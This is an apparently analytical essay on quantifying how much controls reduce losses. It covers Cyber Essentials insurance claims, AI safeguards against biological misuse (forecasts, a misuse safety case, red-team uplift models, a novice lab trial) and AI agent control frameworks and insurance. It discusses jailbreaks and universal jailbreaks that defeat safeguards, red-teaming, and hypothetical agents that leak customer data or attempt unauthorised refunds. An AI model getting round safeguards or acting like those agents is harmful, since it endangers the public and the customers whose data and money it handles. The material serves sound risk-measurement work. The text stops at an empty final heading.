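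Of the 200 flaws, Such and colleagues counted 131 as fully mitigated, 61 as partly mitigated and 8 as not mitigated. Even if partial mitigation counts in full, the controls mitigated 96%. DSIT's evaluation gives a higher figure of 99% for the 200 flaws, but in the 2015 report, the figure of more than 99% refers to flaws in the interviewed firms' networks.

The 2015 report also found that none of the attacks would have been mitigated without the controls. The report compares firms that have all five controls with firms that have none, but many uncertified firms already have some. A firm that already has a firewall and antivirus software gains only what the other controls add. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses said they followed the scheme's technical controls in all five areas, far more than had a certificate.

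Security updates helped mitigate the most flaws, and access control the fewest. Like the coverage percentages for other catalogues, these counts do not measure how much loss the controls prevented.

### From flaws to losses

Such and colleagues assume that firms install updates promptly and follow the scheme's guidance almost perfectly, but acknowledge that real firms may not. They also consider only remote attacks that use widely available tools, so their results exclude phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. If the attacks they studied cause 40% of a firm's losses and the controls stop 69% of those attacks, total losses fall by about 28%.

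Random sampling is also a problem because attackers choose which flaws to use. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, which would be about seven of the 137. If those seven were a random selection, the controls would fully mitigate about five of them on average and would have only a 7% chance of fully mitigating all seven. If attackers preferred flaws that had no update yet, the controls might fully mitigate none of them.

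The opposite is also possible. Anne W writes that even sophisticated attackers repeatedly exploit basic weaknesses. If attackers mostly use old flaws that firms have neglected to fix, the controls could stop nearly all of these attacks. The sample cannot settle this because it doesn't show how often attackers used each flaw.

The results also describe an older version of the scheme. GRC Solutions' *How to Get Cyber Essentials Certified in 2026* (2026) reports that a new set of assessment questions has applied since 27 April 2026.

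### The insurance figure

Insurance claims come closer to measuring losses. Official statements about them have become more favourable over time:

| Year of statement | Difference for certified organisations | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% less likely to claim (small and medium-sized firms) | Not stated |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims | Uncertified holders of the same policy |
| 2024 | 92% fewer claims | Organisations without certification |

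The 60% figure comes from NCSC (2022). DSIT's evaluation takes the 80% figure from the NCSC's 2023 annual review, which used claims data from 2022. The 92% figure appeared in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). A month later, the cyber security minister, Clark, used it in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* to argue that the government could "now prove" the scheme's effectiveness.

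Anne W attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance. These statements all omit the number of firms and claims, and whether the insurer adjusted for differences between the groups.

The number of claims matters because small firms rarely make them. Coalition's smallest policyholders had a yearly claim rate of 1.21%. At that rate, 1,000 certified firms would make about 12 claims a year if certification had no effect. One claim would be a 92% reduction, but three would be a 75% reduction. With 20,000 certified firms, a 92% reduction would mean about 19 claims instead of 240, a gap too large for chance to explain.

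The trend is also hard to explain as a growing effect of the controls. Between the 2022 and 2024 statements, the claim rate of certified firms fell from 40% to 8% of the rate for uncertified firms, although the basic controls stayed the same. Firms may have applied the controls better, but the insurer may also have compared different groups of firms.

The 92% figure measures the number of claims, not their size, so even if it is accurate, it does not mean that losses were 92% lower. For example, if uncertified firms made 100 claims averaging £5,000, and an equal number of certified firms made eight claims averaging £20,000, the certified firms would have 92% fewer claims but only 68% lower losses.

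### When careful firms certify more often

Certified firms might make fewer claims because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. This is *self-selection*, a form of confounding. Suppose careful small firms have a 0.5% chance of a claim each year and careless ones have a 2.5% chance. Of the certified firms, 90% are careful, compared with 30% of the uncertified ones. Uncertified firms then have an average claim rate of 1.9%. The rate among certified firms depends on what certification does:

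| True effect of certification on each firm's risk | Claim rate of certified firms | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 63% |
| Cuts it by 50% | 0.35% | 82% |
| Cuts it by 78% | 0.15% | 92% |

A worthless certificate would appear to prevent 63% of claims, slightly more than the official figure for 2022.

In the example, however, careful firms have one fifth of the risk of careless ones, so self-selection alone cannot produce a difference above 80%, even if every careful firm certifies and no careless one does. It could produce a 92% difference only if careless firms had at least 12.5 times the risk of careful ones. The scheme therefore plausibly prevents some claims, unless the groups also differ in other ways.

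Size could be one such difference, since only organisations with a turnover below £20 million qualify for the free insurance. Coalition's smallest policyholders were 79% less likely to claim than its largest. If size made the uncertified group riskier by the same factor, the apparent reduction in the example would rise from 63% to 92%, even if certification had no effect. Such a large size gap is unlikely if the insurer compared holders of the same policy, as it did for the 80% figure.

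How firms get the insurance may matter too. Certified small firms receive it automatically, while uncertified firms have to buy it, and Dingchen Ning's study suggests that riskier firms are more likely to buy it. Firms with free cover may also forget they have it and never claim.

DSIT's survey offers some evidence of self-selection. Current and former certificate holders rated how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. DSIT suggests that these organisations may already have been inclined towards good security, or may overestimate what they would have done. Current and former holders were also more likely to use ISO 27001 (26%) than organisations that had never certified (11%).

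CyberSmart calculates that a customer, regulator, insurer or other outside body required about 29% of certificates in the year to June 2026. The other 71% were voluntary, although some of the firms that got them may have felt pressure from customers.

### What the government evaluation measured

DSIT's evaluators considered three ways to estimate what would have happened without the scheme. They could compare certified organisations with others, follow organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, or construct an estimate from baseline statistics. They chose to compare certified organisations with others because it was quicker. In late 2023 they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but did not match the two groups on security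 or exposure to attack.

In the evaluation's survey, 82% of certificate holders said they were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. The evaluation did not try to measure whether certification reduced successful attacks because, according to DSIT, attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them.

Organisations that had never certified were about as confident in their understanding of security as certificate holders. DSIT considers this a likely sign of overconfidence, but certificate holders may be overconfident too.

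Raw comparisons between certified and uncertified organisations can be misleading. In an earlier survey by the research firm Britain Thinks, which DSIT also cites, 50% of certificate holders said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. DSIT attributes the difference to certified organisations noticing more attacks.

The interviews show one way certification could reduce losses. A large business said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring. End-of-life software had the strongest link to claims in Coalition's 2023 report.

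In December 2025, the government still lacked the data for a direct comparison. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said the government knew which organisations had certificates but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year. He cited the insurance data instead.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

There is much less self-selection when a company requires its partners to certify. IASME reports that St James's Place, a wealth manager, made Cyber Essentials Plus mandatory across its partner network and saw about 80% fewer security incidents. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* appears to describe the same case and gives the network's size as more than 2,800 independent businesses.

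This evidence is better than a comparison between volunteers and everyone else, but it has no control group. The number of incidents might have fallen anyway, or the company might have introduced other protections at the same time. Neither account defines an incident or reports how much money the partners lost.

The company could solve most of these problems by requiring half of its partners, chosen by lottery, to certify a year before the rest. An insurer could use the same kind of lottery to test a single control. If uncertified partners made claims at Coalition's rate of 1.21%, about 1,400 firms in each group would be enough to detect an 80% reduction in claims within a year. Detecting a 50% reduction would take about 3,900 in each group.

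The government could run a similar trial by offering free certification. IASME says a funded programme has helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations obtain Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. At Coalition's claim rate, a group that size would make only about four claims a year without certification, so a trial would need many more organisations.

Existing records could also help if the government and insurers linked certificate dates to claims. Analysts could then compare firms that certified because a new contract required it with similar firms that had no such requirement, before and after the contract began. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* already examines how changes in organisations' security practices relate to the impact of incidents, using four waves of data from 2021 to 2024.

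The free policy starts only when a firm certifies, so it cannot provide the earlier claims needed for a before-and-after comparison. Analysts would need claims from firms that already had other insurance, and those firms may differ from the ones that rely on the free cover. They would also need to know which controls each firm had before certifying, to separate the benefit of the controls from that of the certificate. The results would still apply only to the five kinds of control together, because every certified firm must have all of them.

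## Estimating the effect of AI safeguards on biological risk

Insurance claims provide a rough check on how well Cyber Essentials works. There is no such record for epidemics that someone causes with the help of AI, so researchers use expert judgement, models and measurements of individual steps in the process to estimate how much AI safeguards reduce this risk.

The concern is that *large language models* (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. *Uplift* is how much using AI increases an attacker's chance of success, the number of attempts or the damage. Developers try to limit it with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a way around these safeguards.

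### A forecast with and without safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to quantify the risk. TIME reports that the panel answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

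Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They repeated the estimate under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. The last column below gives the expected deaths per year if every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 300 |
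| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% above it. TIME compares it with the 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario. Starting from 1.25%, the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points, or 68% of the total risk and 89% of the risk that AI added.

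These percentages compare medians, and the median estimate in each row can come from a different expert. For example, three experts might put the risk at 0.5%, 1.25% and 10% without safeguards, and at 0.4%, 0.1% and 9% with them. The median would fall by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but two of the three experts would expect reductions of only 20% and 10%, while the other would expect 92%.

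Confounding can also lead forecasts of this kind to mix cause with association. A government that requires DNA screening probably takes other biosecurity measures too, such as watching for outbreaks. An expert who imagines such a government may lower the risk estimate partly because of those other measures.

### What the package contains

The 0.4% estimate assumes that frontier models, the most capable ones, are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can download their *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also assumes that developers protect these models against jailbreaks, and that major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

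The figure doesn't show how much each measure contributes. Screening alone might bring the risk down to 0.5%, with the measures on models reducing it by only another 0.1 points, but the reverse would fit the 0.4% equally well. Neither an AI company valuing its own safeguards nor a government considering only a screening law could therefore use the 0.85 points as its estimate.

The measures also act at different stages. Safeguards on a model affect only attackers who use that model, whereas screening can stop an order regardless of which model, if any, the customer used. Screening could therefore reduce the 0.3% baseline as well as the risk that AI adds.

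### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) estimates the effect of the safeguards on a single AI assistant, starting from a measurement. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold, *T*, which the developer must choose. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI companies' risk thresholds are often only implicit in their responses, such as restricting access, and not based on measurable evidence of harm.

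The developer pays a group of people, called a *red team*, to test the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long the red team takes to get useful answers to them. This gives *E*, the time that the safeguards would add for an attacker who needed the same answers.

An *uplift model* then converts time into harm:

*expected annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

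Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage per success. The chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* months of work is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, so this is the loss equation again. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (For the case with no assistant, the paper prints the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This is apparently a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

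Safeguards enter the model only as lost time:

*p with safeguards (t + E) = p without safeguards (t)*

If safeguards delay an attacker by three months, someone who would have reached a 1% chance of success after three months reaches it after six, and many attackers will have stopped by then.

Suppose there are five attempts a year and a success costs $10 billion. Of the attackers, 70% stop after one month, 20% after six months and 10% after a year. The safeguards double the time that any given progress takes, so the 6-month and 12-month figures in the last row are the unprotected assistant's figures for three and six months. (All of these numbers are invented.)

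| | Success after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Average | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.3% | $150 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 0% | 4% | 10% | 1.8% | $900 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0.6% | $300 million |

The unprotected assistant adds $750 million of expected loss, and the safeguards remove $600 million of that. The remaining uplift is $150 million, so the developer could release the assistant if *T* were $200 million but not if *T* were $100 million.

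Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false but believe a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes instead that more people will try if AI makes success more likely. In his model of attacks by individuals or very small groups, the share of science graduates who try in a given year doubles. If AI doubled the number of attempts in the example even with safeguards in place, the safeguarded assistant's expected loss would be $600 million and its uplift $450 million.

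Righetti's model multiplies six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. He considers AI systems that would enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and would also help them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, these systems would raise the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the estimate with AI is 0.15% to 13%, so the low end equals his central estimate without AI. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

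### Attackers who give up or switch

A blocked attacker may switch to another model or proceed without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a year ask a protected assistant for help with a harmful plan, and that each success causes $1 billion in losses. A plan succeeds 1% of the time with the assistant's help, 0.6% with help from a less capable model that anyone can download, and 0.2% with no AI. The safeguards block 90 of the 100 people completely, and the other ten get full help.

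| What the 90 blocked people do | Expected successes per year | Expected annual loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, so nobody is blocked | 1.00 | $1,000 million | – |
| All give up | 0.10 | $100 million | 90% |
| All continue without AI | 0.28 | $280 million | 72% |
| Half give up, half switch to the open model | 0.37 | $370 million | 63% |
| All switch to the open model | 0.64 | $640 million | 36% |
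| All switch to an open model as capable as the assistant | 1.00 | $1,000 million | 0% |

The safeguards block 90% of people in every row after the first, but the share of the loss they prevent ranges from 0% to 90%. Multi-factor authentication had the same problem when an attacker could choose an account without it. A developer can test its own model to measure the share of people blocked, but what those people do next depends on which other models exist.

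Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people can use and adapt open models privately, beyond any regulator's reach. It also says frontier developers are much more likely to have the computing power to create something novel. If so, the last row overstates what attackers can get elsewhere, at least for the most demanding plans.

DNA screening remains more effective when attackers switch. If screening halved every chance of success in the example, it would halve the loss in every row, including the last. Clymer and colleagues allow for such measures, which lower the chance of success or the damage without making the assistant harder to misuse.

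Open models also affect what a developer has to prove. Without safeguards, the assistant in the example adds 0.8 successes a year if the alternative is no AI, but only 0.4 if everyone would otherwise use the open model. The developer may therefore meet its threshold because somebody else has released a dangerous model. The lower figure is a fair measure of what the assistant adds, but a poor measure of public safety because it excludes the risk from the open model.

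### Safeguards that fail together

The share of requests that safeguards block can also be a poor measure of how much they reduce risk. Suppose a plan requires answers to 20 requests and the safeguards block 90% of requests. If they block each request independently and each attacker makes each request only once, practically nobody gets all 20 answers. If they block everything from 90% of attackers and nothing from the other 10%, one attacker in ten gets all 20. A test that counted only blocked requests would give a result of 90% in both cases.

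A universal jailbreak, which works on any request, is closer to the second pattern. Clymer and colleagues model this common-cause failure as a sudden loss of all safeguards. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time.

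The three-month figure comes from example inputs. The approach also depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues assume that no attacker succeeds in less than two weeks, and they leave open how to handle harm that takes only a few requests or a few days.

A developer may also miss dependence between safeguards by testing them one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the safety case, explains that the method tests components separately and combines the results because testing everything at once is often impractical. For example, Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately from the other safeguards, then add the delay that bans would cause to the red team's total time. That sum is too high if whatever gets an attacker past the other safeguards also makes a ban less likely.

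*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Barrett and colleagues (2025) that combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work to produce one overall estimate of risk. The example is the safeguards on a model that users access through its developer's servers. The framework faces a related difficulty because high confidence in the main claim of such a safety case requires very high confidence in every claim beneath it, and simple ways of combining those claims often assume that they are independent.

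The safety case by Clymer and colleagues rests on 11 lowest-level claims, such as that the red team is more skilled than real novices. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 11 were true would be only 57%. The chance can be higher if the claims are not independent, since a developer careful enough to get one right may get most of the others right too.

Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case does not replace a full risk model, because it follows one line of argument and is not meant to list every route to harm. In the example, the claim that the assistant adds serious risk through only one route rests on expert assessment. If the experts have missed a route, the red team's results don't measure the risk from it.

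### Forecasts that few events can score

Insurers can compare thousands of firms in a year, but researchers can observe epidemics in only one world. If the yearly risk of an epidemic were 1.25%, the probability of 50 years without one would be 53%. If the risk were 0.4%, it would be 82%. A long period without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

Expert surveys also disagree. Axios reports that 272 researchers surveyed by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% by 2030 with efforts to reduce the risk, and above 20% without them. Spread over four years, 12% is about 3% a year, several times the 0.4% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. But the surveys asked about different outcomes. The MIT and Queensland survey counted more than a million deaths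 or $100 billion in damage, and a cyberattack could cause that much damage. We can't tell from either survey which group has better judgement.

Some intermediate forecasts can already be checked. Most of the Institute's participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. This met the condition for the 1.5% estimate but didn't show that the estimate was right. Experts who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged how much that would affect the risk.

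### A laboratory trial as a check on one estimate

A test score does not show whether a novice with an AI model can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that are also steps in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

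Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and LLMs | 27% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without LLMs succeeded, compared with four of the 77 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, a standard 95% range for the effect of LLMs on the success rate is wide, from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. The trial therefore rules out the 15-point gain in the forecasts, but not a gain of up to about 7 points.

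An analyst can use the trial's result to correct an uplift estimate. Suppose the analyst starts from the forecasts, which imply that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 6.75. The trial's ratio is 0.79, with a range of about 0.2 to 2.8. Weighting the two ratios by their precision gives about 1.4, with a range of 0.6 to 3.3.

This correction lowers the estimated value of safeguards. If the expected annual loss without AI is $100 million and rises in proportion to novices' success, perfect safeguards would prevent $125 million in losses a year at a ratio of 2.25, but only about $44 million at the corrected ratio. The range still includes both no benefit and a benefit of $230 million a year.

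The forecasters corrected their own risk estimates by a smaller amount. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition of such an outbreak also covers laboratory accidents, so part of the risk is unrelated to novices using AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer LLMs and 5% succeeded without them, the median forecast of the risk would be 0.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median forecasts were that 27% would succeed with LLMs and that the risk was 0.3%. Different people may have given the two median answers, or the forecasters may not have connected the questions.

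The 2025 study of safeguards estimated the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% by assuming that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the mid-2025 trial, about one novice in twenty completed tasks that cover only part of that work. The 0.85-point reduction therefore applies to a much more dangerous situation than the one the trial found. More time or more capable models could bring the trial's results closer to the study's assumption. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with LLMs if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

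Active Site removed safeguards from some models, so its trial measured uplift but did not fully test what safeguards prevent. A later trial could add a third group that uses the same models with their safeguards in place. If the unprotected models raised success to 25% and the safeguards brought it back to 10%, about 100 novices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial still wouldn't show how many people would switch to another model.

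## Control frameworks, insurance and incident data for AI systems

AI systems also cause losses far smaller than an epidemic. An *AI agent*, a system that can take actions such as issuing refunds as well as write text, may pay the wrong person or show one customer another's data. Such losses could happen often enough for insurers to count them, as they count cyber claims. To repeat the claims studies from information security, insurers would need a list of controls to ask policyholders about, policies that cover AI losses, and enough incidents to compare with the policyholders' answers.

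### How the AI frameworks treat loss

Several control frameworks for AI already exist or are in preparation:

| Framework | Contents | Status in late 2026 | Link to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | Voluntary; NIST is revising version 1.0 | Defines risk by probability and harm, but gives no estimates |
| NIST control overlays | SP 800-53 controls adapted to five uses of AI | A concept paper and one outline | None stated |
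| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI within an organisation | Published in 2023 | No known link to insurance prices |
| AIUC-1 | 51 requirements for AI agents | Latest release July 2026 | May earn better insurance terms, but gives no loss figures |

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closest to the loss equation. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Each organisation has to estimate both and decide how much risk to accept. NIST warns that there are no agreed metrics, that laboratory results may differ from those in real use, and that a developer may not share its methods with the firm that deploys its model.

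NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves the question of whether the framework improves AI systems to future work. NIST is now revising the framework for other reasons. According to its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

An *overlay* is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a NIST project to develop overlays for AI developers and for users of chatbots, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. (NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026, following an executive order.) The project page listed no public draft in early December 2026. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) asked readers which further controls to include. Showing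 how much loss an overlay's controls prevent would require new evidence.

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up. Its requirements include limiting the data an agent can reach, filtering malicious inputs and having outside experts test the agent at least every three months. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces all the requirements, and none comes with an estimate of the loss it prevents.

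AIUC instead links its standard to loss through insurance. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that agents which pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Car insurers can base this discount on a long record of crashes, but an insurer of AI agents has to set one before it has many claims, so the discount would reflect a belief about how well the controls work. An unsigned comparison on the website AgentCertified calls AIUC-1 the first standard to link audits to insurance pricing, and says that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework does so.

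AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. It acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance. Lenient certificates would attract customers but could also lead to more claims. How much the risk of claims restrains AIUC depends on its share of the losses, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that other insurers back its policies. The auditors also have a commercial interest. The standards company BSI, for example, advertises its own AIUC-1 audits in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

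AIUC cautions that a certificate does not guarantee safety, and that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If one test misses a weakness, every agent that passed it may have that weakness.

### A FAIR estimate for an AI agent

The FAIR Institute applies its loss equation to AI under the name FAIR-AIR. The Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* describes five steps for an analyst: identify how the firm is exposed to AI, describe possible losses, estimate their probability and size, find the main causes, and compare ways to reduce them. In the playbook's sample result, employees have a 5% chance of leaking sensitive data through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million, so the expected annual loss is $250,000. The playbook's author works for Safe Security, a software company that advises the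 Institute.

Controls affect the risk estimate mainly through susceptibility, the chance that a harmful action causes a loss. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes a 2023 conference session on estimating susceptibility for leaks of confidential data. The speakers used a library that maps AI controls to FAIR-CAM's functions.

The numbers in this example are invented. A retailer's AI agent answers customers' questions and can look up their orders. Each year it has contact with 1,000 people who would like to see other customers' data. One in five of them tries, and 5% of those attempts succeed, so there are ten disclosures a year. Each disclosure costs $40,000 on average, so the expected annual loss is $400,000.

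The agent also mixes up customers by accident in one of every 100,000 conversations. It has a million conversations a year, so this causes another ten disclosures. They expose fewer records and cost $10,000 each, which adds $100,000.

The retailer considers two controls from AIUC-1. An input filter would block 80% of the attacks that now succeed, but would not prevent accidents. An access limit would let the agent open only the logged-in customer's records. It would stop 90% of both attacks and accidents, rather than all of them, because of gaps in its configuration.

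| Controls | Loss from attacks | Loss from accidents | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Input filter | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Access limit | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Both, failing independently | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Both, but the filter misses every attack that gets past the limit | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The filter prevents $320,000 of loss a year by itself. If the access limit is already in place, the filter prevents $32,000 a year when the two controls fail independently, and no loss under the assumptions of the last row. An auditor who confirmed only that the retailer had both controls could not tell which of the last two rows applied.

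Tests can supply some of these inputs. If outside experts made 1,000 attempts to obtain other customers' data and 50 succeeded, that would support a susceptibility estimate of 5%. But the retailer's real attackers may be less skilled than the experts, or may copy one another. If someone publishes a request that works, attempts could rise sharply and most could succeed until the retailer fixes the weakness.

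Other controls change the size of a loss. AIUC's submission describes an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and its suggested controls include a limit on transactions. A limit of $200 per refund would cap the loss from each one, but the retailer would also need to limit the number of refunds to cap the total loss.

An estimate can also go out of date quickly. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* criticises traditional supplier reviews for relying on certificates that describe a single point in time. AIUC recommends a new assessment after material changes, such as a different model version, a new tool or wider permissions. In the example, the retailer would have to re-estimate susceptibility if it let the agent search all customer records to handle complaints.

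### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Many liability policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, because they cover broad classes of accidents and mistakes unless an exclusion applies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* compares this to "silent cyber", the cyber losses that older policies covered because nothing excluded them. Insurers eventually excluded many of those losses and sold separate cyber policies, and they are now doing the same with AI much faster.

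In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published three generative AI exclusions for *commercial general liability* policies. These policies cover a firm when it injures people or damages property. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a firm's products and completed work.

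The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims that arise from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions have also appeared in professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services.

According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a review of state records found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the same number but describes the exclusions as in force. Insurers file forms with state regulators before using them, and one form may then appear in thousands of policies or in none. The filings therefore show that insurers are interested in excluding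 AI, but it is hard to tell how many firms have lost cover.

Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, but the wording of the exclusions supports his concern, since some define AI broadly enough to include predictive text and clinical software that has been in use for years. A policyholder could argue that such an exclusion is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer.

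Insurers also have to consider that many policyholders may use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If the losses all come from one flaw in a model that every firm uses, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

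An insurer cannot tell from a single firm's loss history which case applies. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and authorities record how many institutions or business lines share a model, data source or agent platform. Insurers could use these records to limit how many policies depend on the same model, data source or platform.

### Dedicated AI policies

Some companies now sell standalone AI insurance. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per organisation, backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, according to a company announcement in FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M*. AIUC claims its policies cover up to $50 million. The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy based on AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

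A dedicated AI policy may also leave gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the policyholder cannot explain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes in the disclosures for its stock market listing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". If a firm uses such a model, its policy could therefore exclude the losses the firm most wants to insure.

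These terms also indicate that insurers want to know which model a firm uses, why it uses it, and whether it can explain the model's behaviour. Under AIUC-1, an applicant must also provide evidence about data access, permissions, testing and plans for handling failures. No insurer appears to have published how much any one of these controls lowers the price of insurance or the number of claims.

Exclusions make it harder to link controls to AI losses, because an insurer that doesn't cover a loss has little reason to record its cause or the controls in place. Even for covered losses, claims handlers may not record the part AI played. For example, if an AI tool adds an error to a patient's notes and the doctor doesn't notice, the insurer could treat the claim as ordinary malpractice, and a later study of AI losses would miss it.

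Dedicated policies should produce better records, but only for the agents that insurers agree to cover. If an insurer covers only agents that pass AIUC-1, it cannot learn from its claims whether agents that fail have higher losses. It could still study controls that certified firms may choose to add, such as human approval of sensitive actions. To avoid the confounding found in cyber insurance data, the insurer would have to record what each agent does, how often it acts and when the firm added the control.

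### Incidents during testing

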